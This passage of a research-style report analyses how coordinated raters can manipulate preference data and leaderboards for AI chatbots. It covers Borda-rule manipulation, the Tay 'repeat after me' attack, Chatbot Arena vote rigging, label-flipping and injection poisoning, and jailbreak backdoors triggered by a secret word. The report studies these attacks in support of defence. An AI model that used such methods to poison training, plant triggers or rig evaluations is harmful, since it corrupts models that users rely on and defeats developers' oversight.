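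Borda's rule is also vulnerable to strategic voting by groups in real elections. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2010) concludes that the rule offers little defence against such groups, and cites strategic voting in Kiribati's 1991 elections for presidential candidates, which used a variant of the rule.

The problem grows with the number of options. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) models an electorate in which some voters share one ranking and the rest rank at random. Everyone who prefers the runner-up to the leader then puts the runner-up first and the leader last. With three candidates, this can succeed as long as no more than 25% of voters share the common ranking. With nine, it can succeed when up to 70% do, and at that limit the voters manipulating the result make up only about 15% of the electorate.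 Moving a rival from second place to last takes away seven points when there are nine candidates but only one when there are three. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers at a time.

A faction that can add its own answers may not have to misreport its rankings. Conitzer and colleagues note that Borda's rule is badly affected by near-copies of an answer. Suppose someone adds a slightly worse version of B to the election above, and every rater ranks it directly below B. B's total rises to 47 and C's only to 35, so B wins on honest rankings. Programmes that let the same people write and rate answers are the most vulnerable to this.

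### What limits the incentive

A single rater often has too little influence to bother ranking falsely. One false ranking in the 23-person election only brings B level with C, and in a larger pool even a tie is unlikely. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* estimates how many people it would take to change the result if every ranking were equally likely. With three candidates, a coalition of at least twice the square root of the number of voters can very likely manipulate a Borda election. That is 200 people out of 10,000. Borda is less vulnerable than plurality voting, in which each person names one favourite, to coalitions smaller than a quarter of the square root, or 25 people out of 10,000. Random rankings tend to produce close elections, so a faction facing a clear majority would need to be larger.

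But a rater's influence depends on how much the others care. Kleine Buening and colleagues analysed a training method that estimates each rater's values separately and then maximises the group's total satisfaction. They proved that in the worst case a single strategic rater could make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and gets their way by pretending to care strongly about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. The proof covers only one method and an extreme case, but the weakness is relevant to commercial slants. Few raters care which brand of sunscreen an answer mentions, so someone who consistently favours one brand may meet little opposition.

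Raters also need information to misreport successfully. B's supporters had to know that B was one point behind C, because five false rankings instead of two would have made A win. Raters on most programmes can't see one another's ratings, and developers seldom publish how they combine the ratings. Conitzer and colleagues say that ignorance of either kind may weaken the incentive to misreport. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (2019) supports this by proving that, in some elections, a voter who doesn't know which of two rules will apply has no false ballot that is sure to help.

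Secrecy is an unreliable defence, however, and Conitzer and colleagues compare it to keeping a computer secure by hiding how it works. Arenas publish their rankings, so a faction can see how close the contest is. A group that rates a chatbot for months can compare its answers before and after each update and learn which kinds of rating seem to influence it. Strategyproof rules, under which no rater can gain by misreporting, would remove the incentive to do so, but they can produce a model that serves the raters as a whole much worse.

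### Fifty sincere raters

Raters who mean every rating they give are harder to judge. Suppose 50 members of an animal welfare charity join a programme that has 1,000 raters in all. They don't lie or open extra accounts. They sincerely prefer veal recipes that mention how farmers keep calves, and they mark down answers that treat eating meat as unremarkable. Coyne doesn't discuss organised groups, but the three roles he describes for raters lead to different conclusions about this one.

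If raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, the 50 are doing the job badly. They should be asking which answer the designers would choose or, in one of Coyne's sample questions, which best fits company policy. Neither their sincerity nor their membership matters, since an unaffiliated rater who ignored the policy would be just as wrong. The designers may overrule them or stop using them. OpenAI took this approach when it recruited raters for InstructGPT. Less than 75% agreement with its researchers was a reason to reject an applicant, but didn't automatically rule them out.

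Raters may instead be there to give evidence. The charity's members may know more than most people about a factual matter, such as whether a farming practice injures calves, and Coyne would have the programme select raters for such knowledge. But if 50 raters learned the facts from the same newsletter, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because their judgments are not independent.

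Sometimes the owner wants to know what the public thinks. If one adult in 200 shares the members' view, a representative group of 1,000 would contain about five such people, but this programme has at least 50. The owner can correct for that by giving each of them less weight, without accusing anyone of bad faith. The wording of the task also matters. If raters are asked whether most people would find an answer offensive, members who give their own opinion are not answering the question they were asked.

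Coyne's remaining role gives raters some authority to decide, and he compares them to a small legislature. He recommends this role for political controversies, where reasonable people disagree and the public has a claim to be heard. A member of the charity whom the owner had picked at random could vote entirely by conviction, and dropping her because she disagreed with the designers would defeat the purpose of asking her. But her authority would come from belonging to a random or representative group whose decisions the designers had agreed to accept, so fifty people who signed up together would not have it, however sincere they were.

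Many programmes don't tell raters which of these jobs they have. InstructGPT's contractors had to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that the standards for this could be the company's, the community's or the contractors' own. If the charity's members get instructions like these and judge by their own convictions, they break no rule.

### Participation or capture

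This is arguably participation, because the programme asked people for their judgement and the 50 gave it. Everyone's ratings reflect their values, and excluding people who have joined a group would favour those who haven't. The pool was probably never neutral either, judging by OpenAssistant's volunteers, who were mostly male.

Organising may also be the only way for a minority to show how much it cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information may determine whether a poorer student can afford college. Pairwise ratings record which answer each person prefers but not how strongly, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Few people would call it an attack if a students' group responded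 by encouraging low-income users to rate answers.

The argument for calling it capture begins with the fact that many of the people affected don't take part. In an election, both sides know about the contest and can bring out their supporters, but hardly anyone knows when a rating programme is open. Livestock farmers can't answer a campaign they have never heard of, and most of the people who will use the model had no say in it. The developer may then present the outcome as what people prefer. Coyne calls it misattribution when a developer's account of its ratings doesn't match how the programme works, and warns that this can make developers seem less responsible for a model they still control.

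The capture argument is the stronger one when a developer claims to speak for the public, but the fault is then mainly the developer's. The members' ratings are all genuine, but that doesn't show that the pool of raters resembles the population. If the developer claims only to have collected volunteers' opinions and reports who the volunteers were, the 50 members are participants like anyone else.

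### Where manipulation begins

The charity's members could go further than rating sincerely, and each further step would distort something different.

| Conduct | Are the ratings honest? | One account per person? | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere rating | Yes | Yes | Nothing in itself |
| Recruiting the like-minded | Yes | Yes | Who is in the pool |
| Misreporting | No | Yes | What people appear to prefer |
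| Fake accounts | Sometimes | No | How many people appear to prefer it |

Recruitment by itself is a normal part of public life. The well-known figures who publicised OpenAssistant in Spanish changed its pool of contributors considerably, and nobody has accused them of cheating. Recruitment becomes deceptive when recruits hide a connection that the programme has asked them to declare, or rate to a shared plan after agreeing to use their own judgement. The proposed adverts aimed at paid raters are a borderline case. Any raters they persuaded would be rating sincerely, but if a developer had hired those raters to apply its guidelines, the advertiser would be replacing some of the developer's instructions with its own.

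Misreporting is manipulation even when the cause is good, because it misleads the owner about what the rater thinks. On a numerical scale, a rater can misreport by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5. By giving 0 instead, the rater lowers it to 4, closer to the 3 they think the answer deserves.

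Manipulation is harder to identify when raters have no opinion to misreport. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that many ratings don't express settled preferences, a group's voting guide will sometimes give a member a view instead of overriding one. Asking whether that member lied may not help, so it is more useful to ask whether they compared the two answers or just followed the guide.

Fake accounts are manipulation even when every rating is sincere. A person who runs 50 accounts may believe everything they submit, but they mislead the owner about how many people agree with them. Voting theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Conitzer and colleagues observe that this property is irrelevant when people at a meeting vote by raising their hands, but matters when they vote over the internet, as most raters do.

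## What has been tried on real rating platforms

There seems to be no documented case of coordinated raters changing the values of a public chatbot. People have worked together to make a chatbot offensive, sold junk to a company that prepares training data, and traded dozens of rater accounts. Researchers have tested, on copies of real votes, how easily a group could raise a model's rank in an arena. Other claims of manipulation are only suspicions, though some are plausible.

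### The attack on Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Tay soon began posting racist abuse, and Microsoft shut it down about 16 hours after launch. In its apology, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The company said it had built a lot of filtering into Tay and tested it with varied groups of users before the release.

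Some of the attackers came from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reports threads about Tay there and describes the board's regulars as people who enjoy provoking anyone mainstream or politically correct. They probably wanted to amuse themselves and embarrass Microsoft, not to change the chatbot's opinions permanently. Their main trick was to tell Tay "repeat after me", which made it post whatever they typed next.

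Sources disagree on whether Tay learned anything from them. According to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, the trick worked because of a scripted rule left over from an open-source chatbot library, which Microsoft should have caught in testing. If so, Tay was repeating text on command and no model changed. The magazine Reason held that Tay also drew on the abusive remarks when it replied to other people. One of Tay's developers had told BuzzFeed on launch day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. The two blogs relied on each other's research, so they count as one source. Both explanations could be true of different tweets.

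Tay is good evidence that strangers will organise within hours to spoil a public chatbot just for fun. It is weaker evidence about preference ratings, because nobody in that incident rated answers. Ratings also don't change a model until the developer trains on them, which leaves time to check them.

### False words in reCAPTCHA

reCAPTCHA, an older system, shows how much protection a developer can get from asking several people the same question. It turned a website's security check into transcription work by showing each visitor two distorted words. *reCaptcha Science* explains that the system already had the answer for one of them, the control word. The other came from a scanned page and was a word that software had failed to read. A visitor who guessed which was which could type anything for the unknown word and still get through.

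The system therefore compared visitors' answers. Discover reported that if the first three people to see an unknown word typed the same thing, reCAPTCHA accepted their answer and began using the word as a control. If their answers differed, it accepted the most common one. In a test on 50 old New York Times articles, containing just over 24,000 words, the method got 216 words wrong.

Message-board users are said to have agreed to type the same offensive word in place of every unknown word. If they did, they were unlikely to succeed. If 1% of visitors joined in and could always spot the unknown word, the chance that the first three people to see a given word all belonged to the group would be one in a million. With 10% of visitors, it would be one in a thousand. Otherwise, the honest majority would usually outvote them. People tell similar stories about Google Translate, which has accepted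 suggested translations from volunteers. Without a record of who took part and what changed, neither story is confirmed.

Most rating programmes have less protection than reCAPTCHA had. If each pair of answers gets only one rating, a group that makes up 10% of the raters and does its share of the work decides the ratings for 10% of the training pairs.

### Spam in work for Google

Scale AI hires people to produce and label training data for AI developers. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale's contractors helped to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises Inc.'s report. The programme was supposed to employ experts in relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information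 and reasoning written by a chatbot.

Contributors spammed Scale's platform for the money. A former contributor told Inc. that people had earned a great deal and that Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe". A former manager who reviewed the work said that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but that nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also recalled that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to a single team. Scale often paid for nonsense because its reviewers could not catch it all, and some of the people it removed came back by disguising their location.

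Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it told staff to refuse or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to run submissions through a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT.

Scale replied that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards had removed spam before anything went to customers. Inc. doesn't appear to have shown otherwise. A passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) only raises the question of whether unqualified workers had lowered the quality of Google's data. Landymore suggests that spam might explain some of the mistakes in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence. Google and Scale parted after Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, apparently because of that sale rather than the spam.

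The episode is better evidence of how easily people could get into the programme than of how they could skew ratings, because the spammers had no shared opinion to promote and at least some of what they submitted was writing rather than preference ratings. A programme that let in hundreds of people who typed gibberish would have had little chance of noticing a few dozen who worked carefully and leaned the same way.

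### Rater accounts for sale

Someone who can't pass a programme's checks may be able to use the account of someone who has. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch investigated the trade in such accounts in *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Most of the accounts it found were for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale. Outlier pays people according to where they live, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth more than one registered in Kenya or India. Some owners sell their accounts, while others let someone in a poorer country do the work and split the pay.

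The reporters first posed as a Spanish resident in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in the resident's name, and said he obtained ten such accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document. They then tried to buy an account from a seller, who took $100 in two instalments, asked for another $50, and never delivered the account.

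Next they advertised for workers, offering 40% of an account's earnings. One applicant said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half. Another said that he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud. For comparison, about 40 contractors supplied all the rankings behind InstructGPT. Nobody has verified the second applicant's claim, and people in this market have good reason to exaggerate.

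Business Insider reported on the same trade in 2025. Its journalists found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake accounts, according to *AI training is booming*, Briefly's digest of the report. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists pointed them out. Scale's internal documents showed that the company had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

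Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it monitors behavior for signs of fraud. An American contractor in Germany said the platform had begun to ban many more people. But the trade continued, with sellers still advertising on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram when Business Insider published its report.

Buyers of rater accounts want Western wages, and there is no sign that any of them tried to slant a model or that a model changed as a result. One buyer told the reporters that poor work gets accounts suspended, which gives buyers a reason to follow the guidelines closely. The trade can still distort ratings unintentionally. A developer that pays for Spanish raters may be getting the judgements of a team in Nairobi, and the PRISM study found that people in different parts of the world rank models differently. A group that did want to slant a model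 could already buy accounts on this market.

### Campaigns by chatbot users

The users most likely to organise are those who feel strongly about a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people attached to the older model campaigned on social media for its return, and OpenAI soon made it available again to paying customers. There seems to be no record of these users agreeing to give GPT-5's answers a thumbs down, or of any other group organising votes for or against a chatbot's answers.

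A lack of reported campaigns to skew thumbs ratings is only weak reassurance, because the ratings are private and outsiders would see no sign of a failed campaign. If a campaign succeeded, they would see only a small change in the model's behaviour after an update, and such changes also happen without a campaign.

### How few votes move a ranking

Arenas are easier to study because their operators have released large numbers of votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran all their attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million votes covering 129 models, so no false votes reached the real ranking. In September 2024, they told Chatbot Arena about its weakness to vote rigging.

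The obvious attack, voting for one's own model whenever it appears, works badly because the site had more than 190 models and each took part in only about 1% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues, cited by Min and colleagues, estimate that gaining a single place this way takes more than 10,000 interactions with the site for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. A daily limit on votes from each internet address could stop most of this voting.

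Min and colleagues found a far more efficient method, which uses every comparison, including those between two other models. It works because the Bradley-Terry model makes each model's score depend on the others'. Suppose a rival has only faced model Y and has beaten it 60% of the time. On Chatbot Arena's scale, this puts the rival about 70 points above Y, whatever Y's score is. If false votes in Y's other comparisons lower its score by 10 points, the rival's score also falls by 10 points, although none of those votes involved the rival. Real models face many opponents, which makes the effect of each vote smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

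With this method, a few hundred added votes could improve a model's rank. Five hundred votes would be 0.03% of the total. In one demonstration with Microsoft's Phi-3-small, about 27,000 ordinary new votes moved the model up one place, while rigged voting moved it up 15. A few hundred rigged votes would produce a smaller rise than 15 places.

The attacker first has to identify the two unnamed models. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to do this by recognising each model's writing. When they wrote, Chatbot Arena already discarded votes where an answer revealed the model's name, looked for bots and odd voting patterns, and could adjust scores for the length and style of answers. The researchers tested further defences and concluded that arenas still needed stronger ones.

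### Attacks with honest votes

Some attacks on a ranking need no false votes. Bradley-Terry scores rank options by Borda count, so Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Leaderboard Hacking* that an arena should share the known weaknesses of Borda elections. They tested this on just over 100,000 public votes covering 55 models.

| Method | What the attacker adds | Largest rise | Does it need false votes? |
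|---|---|---:|:---:|
| Strategic voting | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places | Yes |
| Strategic nomination | 10 copies of another model | 15 places | No |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 comparisons on chosen prompts | 15 places | No |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of these | 45 places | No |

In strategic voting, the attacker casts whichever vote most helps the target model, even in comparisons that don't include it. With 10,000 votes, about 10% of the dataset, 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places. A rise of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models in second to fourth place were the hardest to move.

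In strategic nomination, an attacker tries to raise a target model's rank by entering copies of another model that the target usually beats and the target's rivals beat less often. Conitzer and colleagues described the same problem for Borda's rule, with near-copies of answers instead of models. In a simulation that assumed each copy would perform exactly like the original, one model rose from 19th place to 4th, but most gained between one and seven places.

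Strategic prompting exploits raters' freedom to ask anything. An attacker who knows that a model is unusually good at Hungarian asks questions in Hungarian and then votes honestly for the better answer. Hungarian was the best language for Reka Core, which rose from 33rd place to 18th. As few as 500 added prompts could change some models' ranks. A site could look for a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but the method also worked when Fleisig and colleagues grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or the need for mathematics. An attack based on those traits would be much harder to spot.

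The figure of 45 places is an extreme. Only nine models rose more than ten places when the researchers combined nomination with prompting, and some hardly moved under any method. The easiest models to move were just below a cluster with slightly higher scores, so a small gain carried them past several others. The number of votes needed depends on the gap to the next model as well as the size of the arena, which probably explains why a few hundred votes can matter among 1.7 million, while a rise of two or three places in a much smaller dataset could take up to 2,000.

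Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000 false votes. Some of its specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the dataset the team tested. The team's main results also assume that the attacker knows which models are competing. Their methods for identifying models had more than 80% precision for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, but only about 40% to 50% for models available solely through a company's servers. Nobody has publicly tried any of this on a live ranking.

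The defences they propose differ with the attack:

- Against strategic voting, an arena could require verified accounts, look for voters whose every choice helps the same model, and stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting.
- Against strategic prompting, it could sort prompts into groups and give each group equal weight, so that a flood of Hungarian counts no more than a trickle.
- Against strategic nomination, it could limit how many similar models anyone may enter, or give less weight to wins by models that do badly overall.

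They tested the last idea using weights taken from a variant of Borda's rule. In its full form, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first. This weighting cut the largest gain through nomination from 15 places to 8, but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The Pacific state of Nauru uses this variant in its elections, and studies that Fleisig and colleagues cite found strategic voting and nomination much less effective there than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary rule. The check on individual voters can miss a group that spreads its false votes over many people, or a voter who misreports only some of the time.

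### Who gets the arena's data

A developer may not need to cheat if a rating platform's rules already favour it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about 2 million comparisons on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

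Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each one's score by 10 points in either direction. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points above the true score they all share.

Companies whose models appeared more often also gathered more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They based these estimates on the share of comparisons that included each company's models, not on a count of the data actually handed over.

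"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much training on Chatbot Arena data helps a model. Raising the arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is a fixed set of test questions drawn from the arena, so the experiment shows that arena data helps a model with arena-style questions. It doesn't show how much the model would have risen in the live ranking, or that any particular company trained on the arena data it received.

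Singh and colleagues asked the arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three versions per company at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena and began asking questions when one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. They disclose this in the paper. LMArena published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues say the extent of the problems is debated.

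### From arena votes to training data

A rigged vote can affect a model's behaviour through the ranking, through the record of the vote itself, or through both.

When a ranking is used to choose which version of a model to release, false votes can only affect which already trained version the developer picks.

A recorded vote can serve as a preference pair for training. A company can train on the comparisons that involved its own models, if the arena shares them. Anyone can train on the votes the arena has released, including the 100,000 or so that Fleisig and colleagues studied, which are licensed for reuse. Strategic voters often choose the weaker answer, so a model trained on their votes would learn to prefer some bad answers to good ones.

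The damage depends on which models the false votes involve. In a dataset of 1.7 million votes on 129 models, the average model takes part in about 26,000 comparisons. If an attacker casts 500 false votes that all involve one model, they make up about 2% of the votes on that model, which are the ones its developer is most likely to train on. If the attacker instead spreads them evenly over all the models, as in the more efficient attack on rankings, only about eight involve any given model, so they have very little effect on any one company's training data.

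Someone who votes honestly can still skew training by flooding an arena with questions in one language or on one subject, which changes what the resulting dataset covers. Fleisig and colleagues warn that if developers later reuse those prompts to test new models, the test will favour models similar to the one the attacker was promoting.

All these attacks aim to promote a model, whatever opinions it expresses. Spreading an opinion would be easier in one respect, because a group wouldn't need to know which model wrote an answer. Its members could read both answers and vote for the one that took their side. If the models all took that side about equally often, the group's votes would largely cancel out in the ranking, but every vote would still enter the dataset as a preference for the same opinion. A leaderboard can therefore stay stable even when the votes behind it are unsafe to train on.

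## Calculating how many coordinated ratings it takes

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and 400 of them concern one contested question, such as whether cities should cap rents. In each of the 400, one answer supports a cap and the other opposes it. Honest raters prefer the opposing answer 240 times and the supporting answer 160 times. A group that wants the model to support caps then adds its own ratings. Eighty ratings would tie the two sides, and any more would reverse the majority. Two hundred would make the count 360 to 240, turning a 60% majority against caps into a 60% majority for them. Those 200 would be a third of the ratings on the question but only 0.2% of the dataset.

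The same sum works for any question. If n honest ratings give the group's side a share m, and the group wants a share t, it must add

$$k = n\,\frac{t - m}{1 - t}$$

With 400 honest ratings and a starting share of 40%, coordinated raters must add 200 ratings to reach 60% and 2,000 to reach 90%. A bare majority takes far fewer added ratings than near-unanimity, and it takes the fewest on questions that few people have rated. If a question has only 20 ratings, split 12 to 8, five more for the minority side reverse the result.

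### Choosing what to rate

A group whose members already belong to the pool needs fewer ratings, because each one they give replaces an honest one. If 80 of the 240 ratings against rent caps switch to favouring them, 240 ratings favour caps and 160 oppose them, again a 60 to 40 split. Researchers call this label flipping, and they use the term data injection for adding new comparisons. Both are forms of preference poisoning, which means adding or altering preference ratings to make the trained model behave as an attacker wants.

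Either way, the group has to reach the right comparisons. If the developer assigned them at random, a group that made up a third of all raters would judge about 133 of the 400 comparisons on rent caps. The honest raters would split the other 267 by 160 to 107 against caps, so the total would be 240 to 160 for caps. The group could get this result with 0.2% of the ratings if its members picked their questions, but under random assignment it would need to be a third of the whole pool, or a sixth to produce a tie.

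Random assignment works only if the developer decides who rates what. People who use a chatbot or visit an arena choose what to ask, so a group can concentrate its ratings on one subject.

### From a vote count to a trained model

Training can make a small lead larger. If the drift penalty β is 0.1, as in the earlier examples, a model that starts out giving both answers equally often would end up as follows.

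| Ratings the group adds | Share of ratings for its answer | Share of the model's answers, β = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40% | 2% |
| 60 | 48% | 30% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 52% | 69% |
| 200 | 60% | 98% |

When the ratings are nearly tied, 40 extra ratings move the model from 30% to 69%. If a developer trains hard towards high scores, the model is most vulnerable on questions where honest raters are nearly evenly divided. These figures are theoretical optima, however, and assume that all 400 comparisons involve the same two answers.

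In practice the answers differ, and the reward model has to find out what the preferred ones have in common. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, analysed what this means for an attacker who can change ratings but not answers. They treat the score as a weighted sum of features, the numbers with which a language model represents a text. If those features stay fixed, the ratings affect training only through one total for each feature:

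$$\sum_i \theta_i\,\big(\phi(a_i) - \phi(b_i)\big)$$

Here θ_i is the share of raters who preferred answer a to answer b in comparison i, and φ lists an answer's features. Two sets of ratings with the same totals produce the same reward model, even if they differ on many individual comparisons.

Comparisons on other subjects can therefore affect the rent question. If the reward model represents support for rent caps and support for a higher minimum wage with much the same features, a group can influence one by rating the other, and an owner who watches only the ratings about rents would miss this. But the overlap also makes the group's task harder, because honest ratings about wages now affect the rent question too, and the group may have to outweigh the choices of far more than 240 people.

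When a dataset has many more ratings than the reward model has features, many different sets of false ratings have the same effect, and some are much smaller than others. Kusaka and colleagues started with an attack that changed 5% of the ratings to make a model's answers longer, then looked for smaller sets of changes that should have the same effect. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, they needed 8% to 13% fewer changes, depending on the model. On one of about 161,000, they needed 20% to 30% fewer. They couldn't reduce the number of changes on a dataset of under 4,000, because it had fewer comparisons than the models had features.

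The attack that used fewer ratings was sometimes weaker. With one small Microsoft model, answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. The method also requires the attacker to know everyone else's ratings, which hardly any rater does, so it is better suited to a developer estimating the worst case than to a group of ordinary raters.

### Damage that reinforcement learning reduces

A poisoned reward model doesn't always produce a poisoned assistant. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a rater who writes harmful requests containing a secret word and then marks the more harmful answer as better. The rater is trying to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves safely until someone uses the word. They altered part of a public Anthropic dataset and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

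Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to make the reward model less accurate when the secret word was present. It then scored the safer answer higher only 44% of the time, down from about 75% and worse than guessing. Without the word, it was as accurate as before, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The finished assistant was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, before it reliably obeyed harmful requests containing the word. They suggest the extra stage of training protects it. The attacker can rate the answers in the dataset, but not the new ones the assistant writes during reinforcement learning. If the assistant almost never writes a harmful answer, the reward model has few chances to reward one.

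That protection may be weaker for opinions. A model that already writes answers on both sides of the rent question doesn't need to discover a new kind of behaviour, and the reward model can favour one side from the start. Rando and Tramèr also found that an attack on a single topic, murder, needed only 3%, although it had little effect on other harmful requests. A group with one cause would be attempting a similarly narrow attack.

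Rando and Tramèr's set-up also favoured the attacker in other ways. The same person wrote each request and rated the answers, nobody checked the ratings, and the reinforcement learning reused the attacker's requests. They took these conditions from Anthropic's published 2022 procedure. They think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. Model size made no clear difference, but comparing models of 7 and 13 billion parameters is weak evidence about today's largest models.

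### Attacks that change only the ratings

Many raters can't write their own requests. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) limited their attacker to changing which answer won a comparison. They used a dataset of 330,000 comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Their goal was longer answers, which cost more to produce, and length is an easy trait to influence.

In the planned attack, the researchers changed 5% of the ratings. The resulting model gave a longer answer than an honestly trained one to 73% of test prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 86. When the researchers instead picked at random among comparisons where the longer answer had lost, the model gave the longer answer to 57% of prompts, slightly more than the 50% expected from two equally wordy models. Random selection also did more visible damage, nearly doubling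 the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while the planned attack raised it only to 9.9%.

Planning therefore matters about as much as numbers. In this experiment, however, the attacker could search the whole dataset for suitable comparisons. Coordinated raters usually see only their own work, so a campaign based on a simple shared rule would probably be closer to the random version. It would be less effective and easier for a developer to notice.

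Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) report much smaller numbers in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, but their results don't show that ten ratings can give a model a chosen opinion. "Offline" means that the developer collects all the ratings before training. The researchers changed 7 of 50 ratings in one test and 10 of 401 in another. They used a simplified form of DPO that adjusts weights on fixed features from DistilBERT, a small language model that predates modern chatbots. They also picked the false ratings first and defined the attacker's goal as whatever those ratings would produce. The experiment tested whether an algorithm could recover those ratings, which it did in a fraction of a second.

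Other researchers have tried injection. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker adds 2,000 ready-made comparisons to Anthropic's data, or 4.6% of the preference pairs. An experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) is more relevant to values, because the added comparisons favour answers with a negative stance towards AI. The attacker supplies 10% of the comparisons, and the developer trains the model with DPO. The experiment adapts its training procedure from *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark of how vulnerable language models are to poisoned data.

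The attacker wrote both answers in a tenth of the dataset. The attack succeeded in 30% of new test cases with a Pythia model but in only 7% with a Qwen model, even though both models had learned to rank the negative answer higher in nearly all the poisoned comparisons they trained on. Evidently, it is much easier for a model to learn which of two given answers wins than to learn to write such answers itself.

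### An attacker with only prompts and thumbs

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what an ordinary user could do without access to the training data or a job as a hired rater. This attacker can type prompts and give thumbs up or thumbs down, but the model writes every answer, so the attacker has to get the model to produce a false statement before rewarding it. Two open models with 7 billion parameters produced the statement in 47% and 68% of tries. OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers tested only on this step, did so in 43%.

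Most of the experiments used KTO, the method that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, to train Zephyr, one of the two small models. The training set had 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from UltraFeedback, the public preference dataset. The attacker tried to make the model treat invented animals as real, repeat false financial news or write code that skips a security check.

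Hillel and colleagues first measured an upper bound by giving the attacker access to the training data. This attacker could insert false statements directly and mark them as good, which chatbot users cannot do. The table shows that result, followed by those for an attacker who can do only what a user can.

| Attacker's access and aim | Model picks the false or insecure option of two | Model produces it in an open answer |
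|---|---:|---:|
| Training data | 97% | 93% |
| User only: invented animals | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| User only: false financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| User only: insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The user's results are weaker than they look, because a model that guessed between two options would pick the false one half the time. At 51%, the model had lost its preference for the truth about the invented animals but hadn't gained a clear preference for the falsehood. The 81% for financial news is a stronger result, although the model was already choosing the false headline about a third of the time.

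Open questions are a better test, because people rarely give a chatbot two statements to choose from. On these questions, the attack failed to teach the model the invented animals and false headlines even when the attacker supplied 40% of the 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model produced false content in 16% of its answers, but a group of users is unlikely to supply half of a large company's ratings.

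Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make it more likely, whereas the invented animals were new to it. Opinions on rent caps are more like the code, since any large model has been trained on arguments for both sides, but this is an analogy that the researchers didn't test.

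They also repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO and describe the effects as comparable, but they report figures of only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. A developer that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with KTO may be more exposed than one that turns its ratings into pairs for DPO, although one small comparison isn't enough to establish this.

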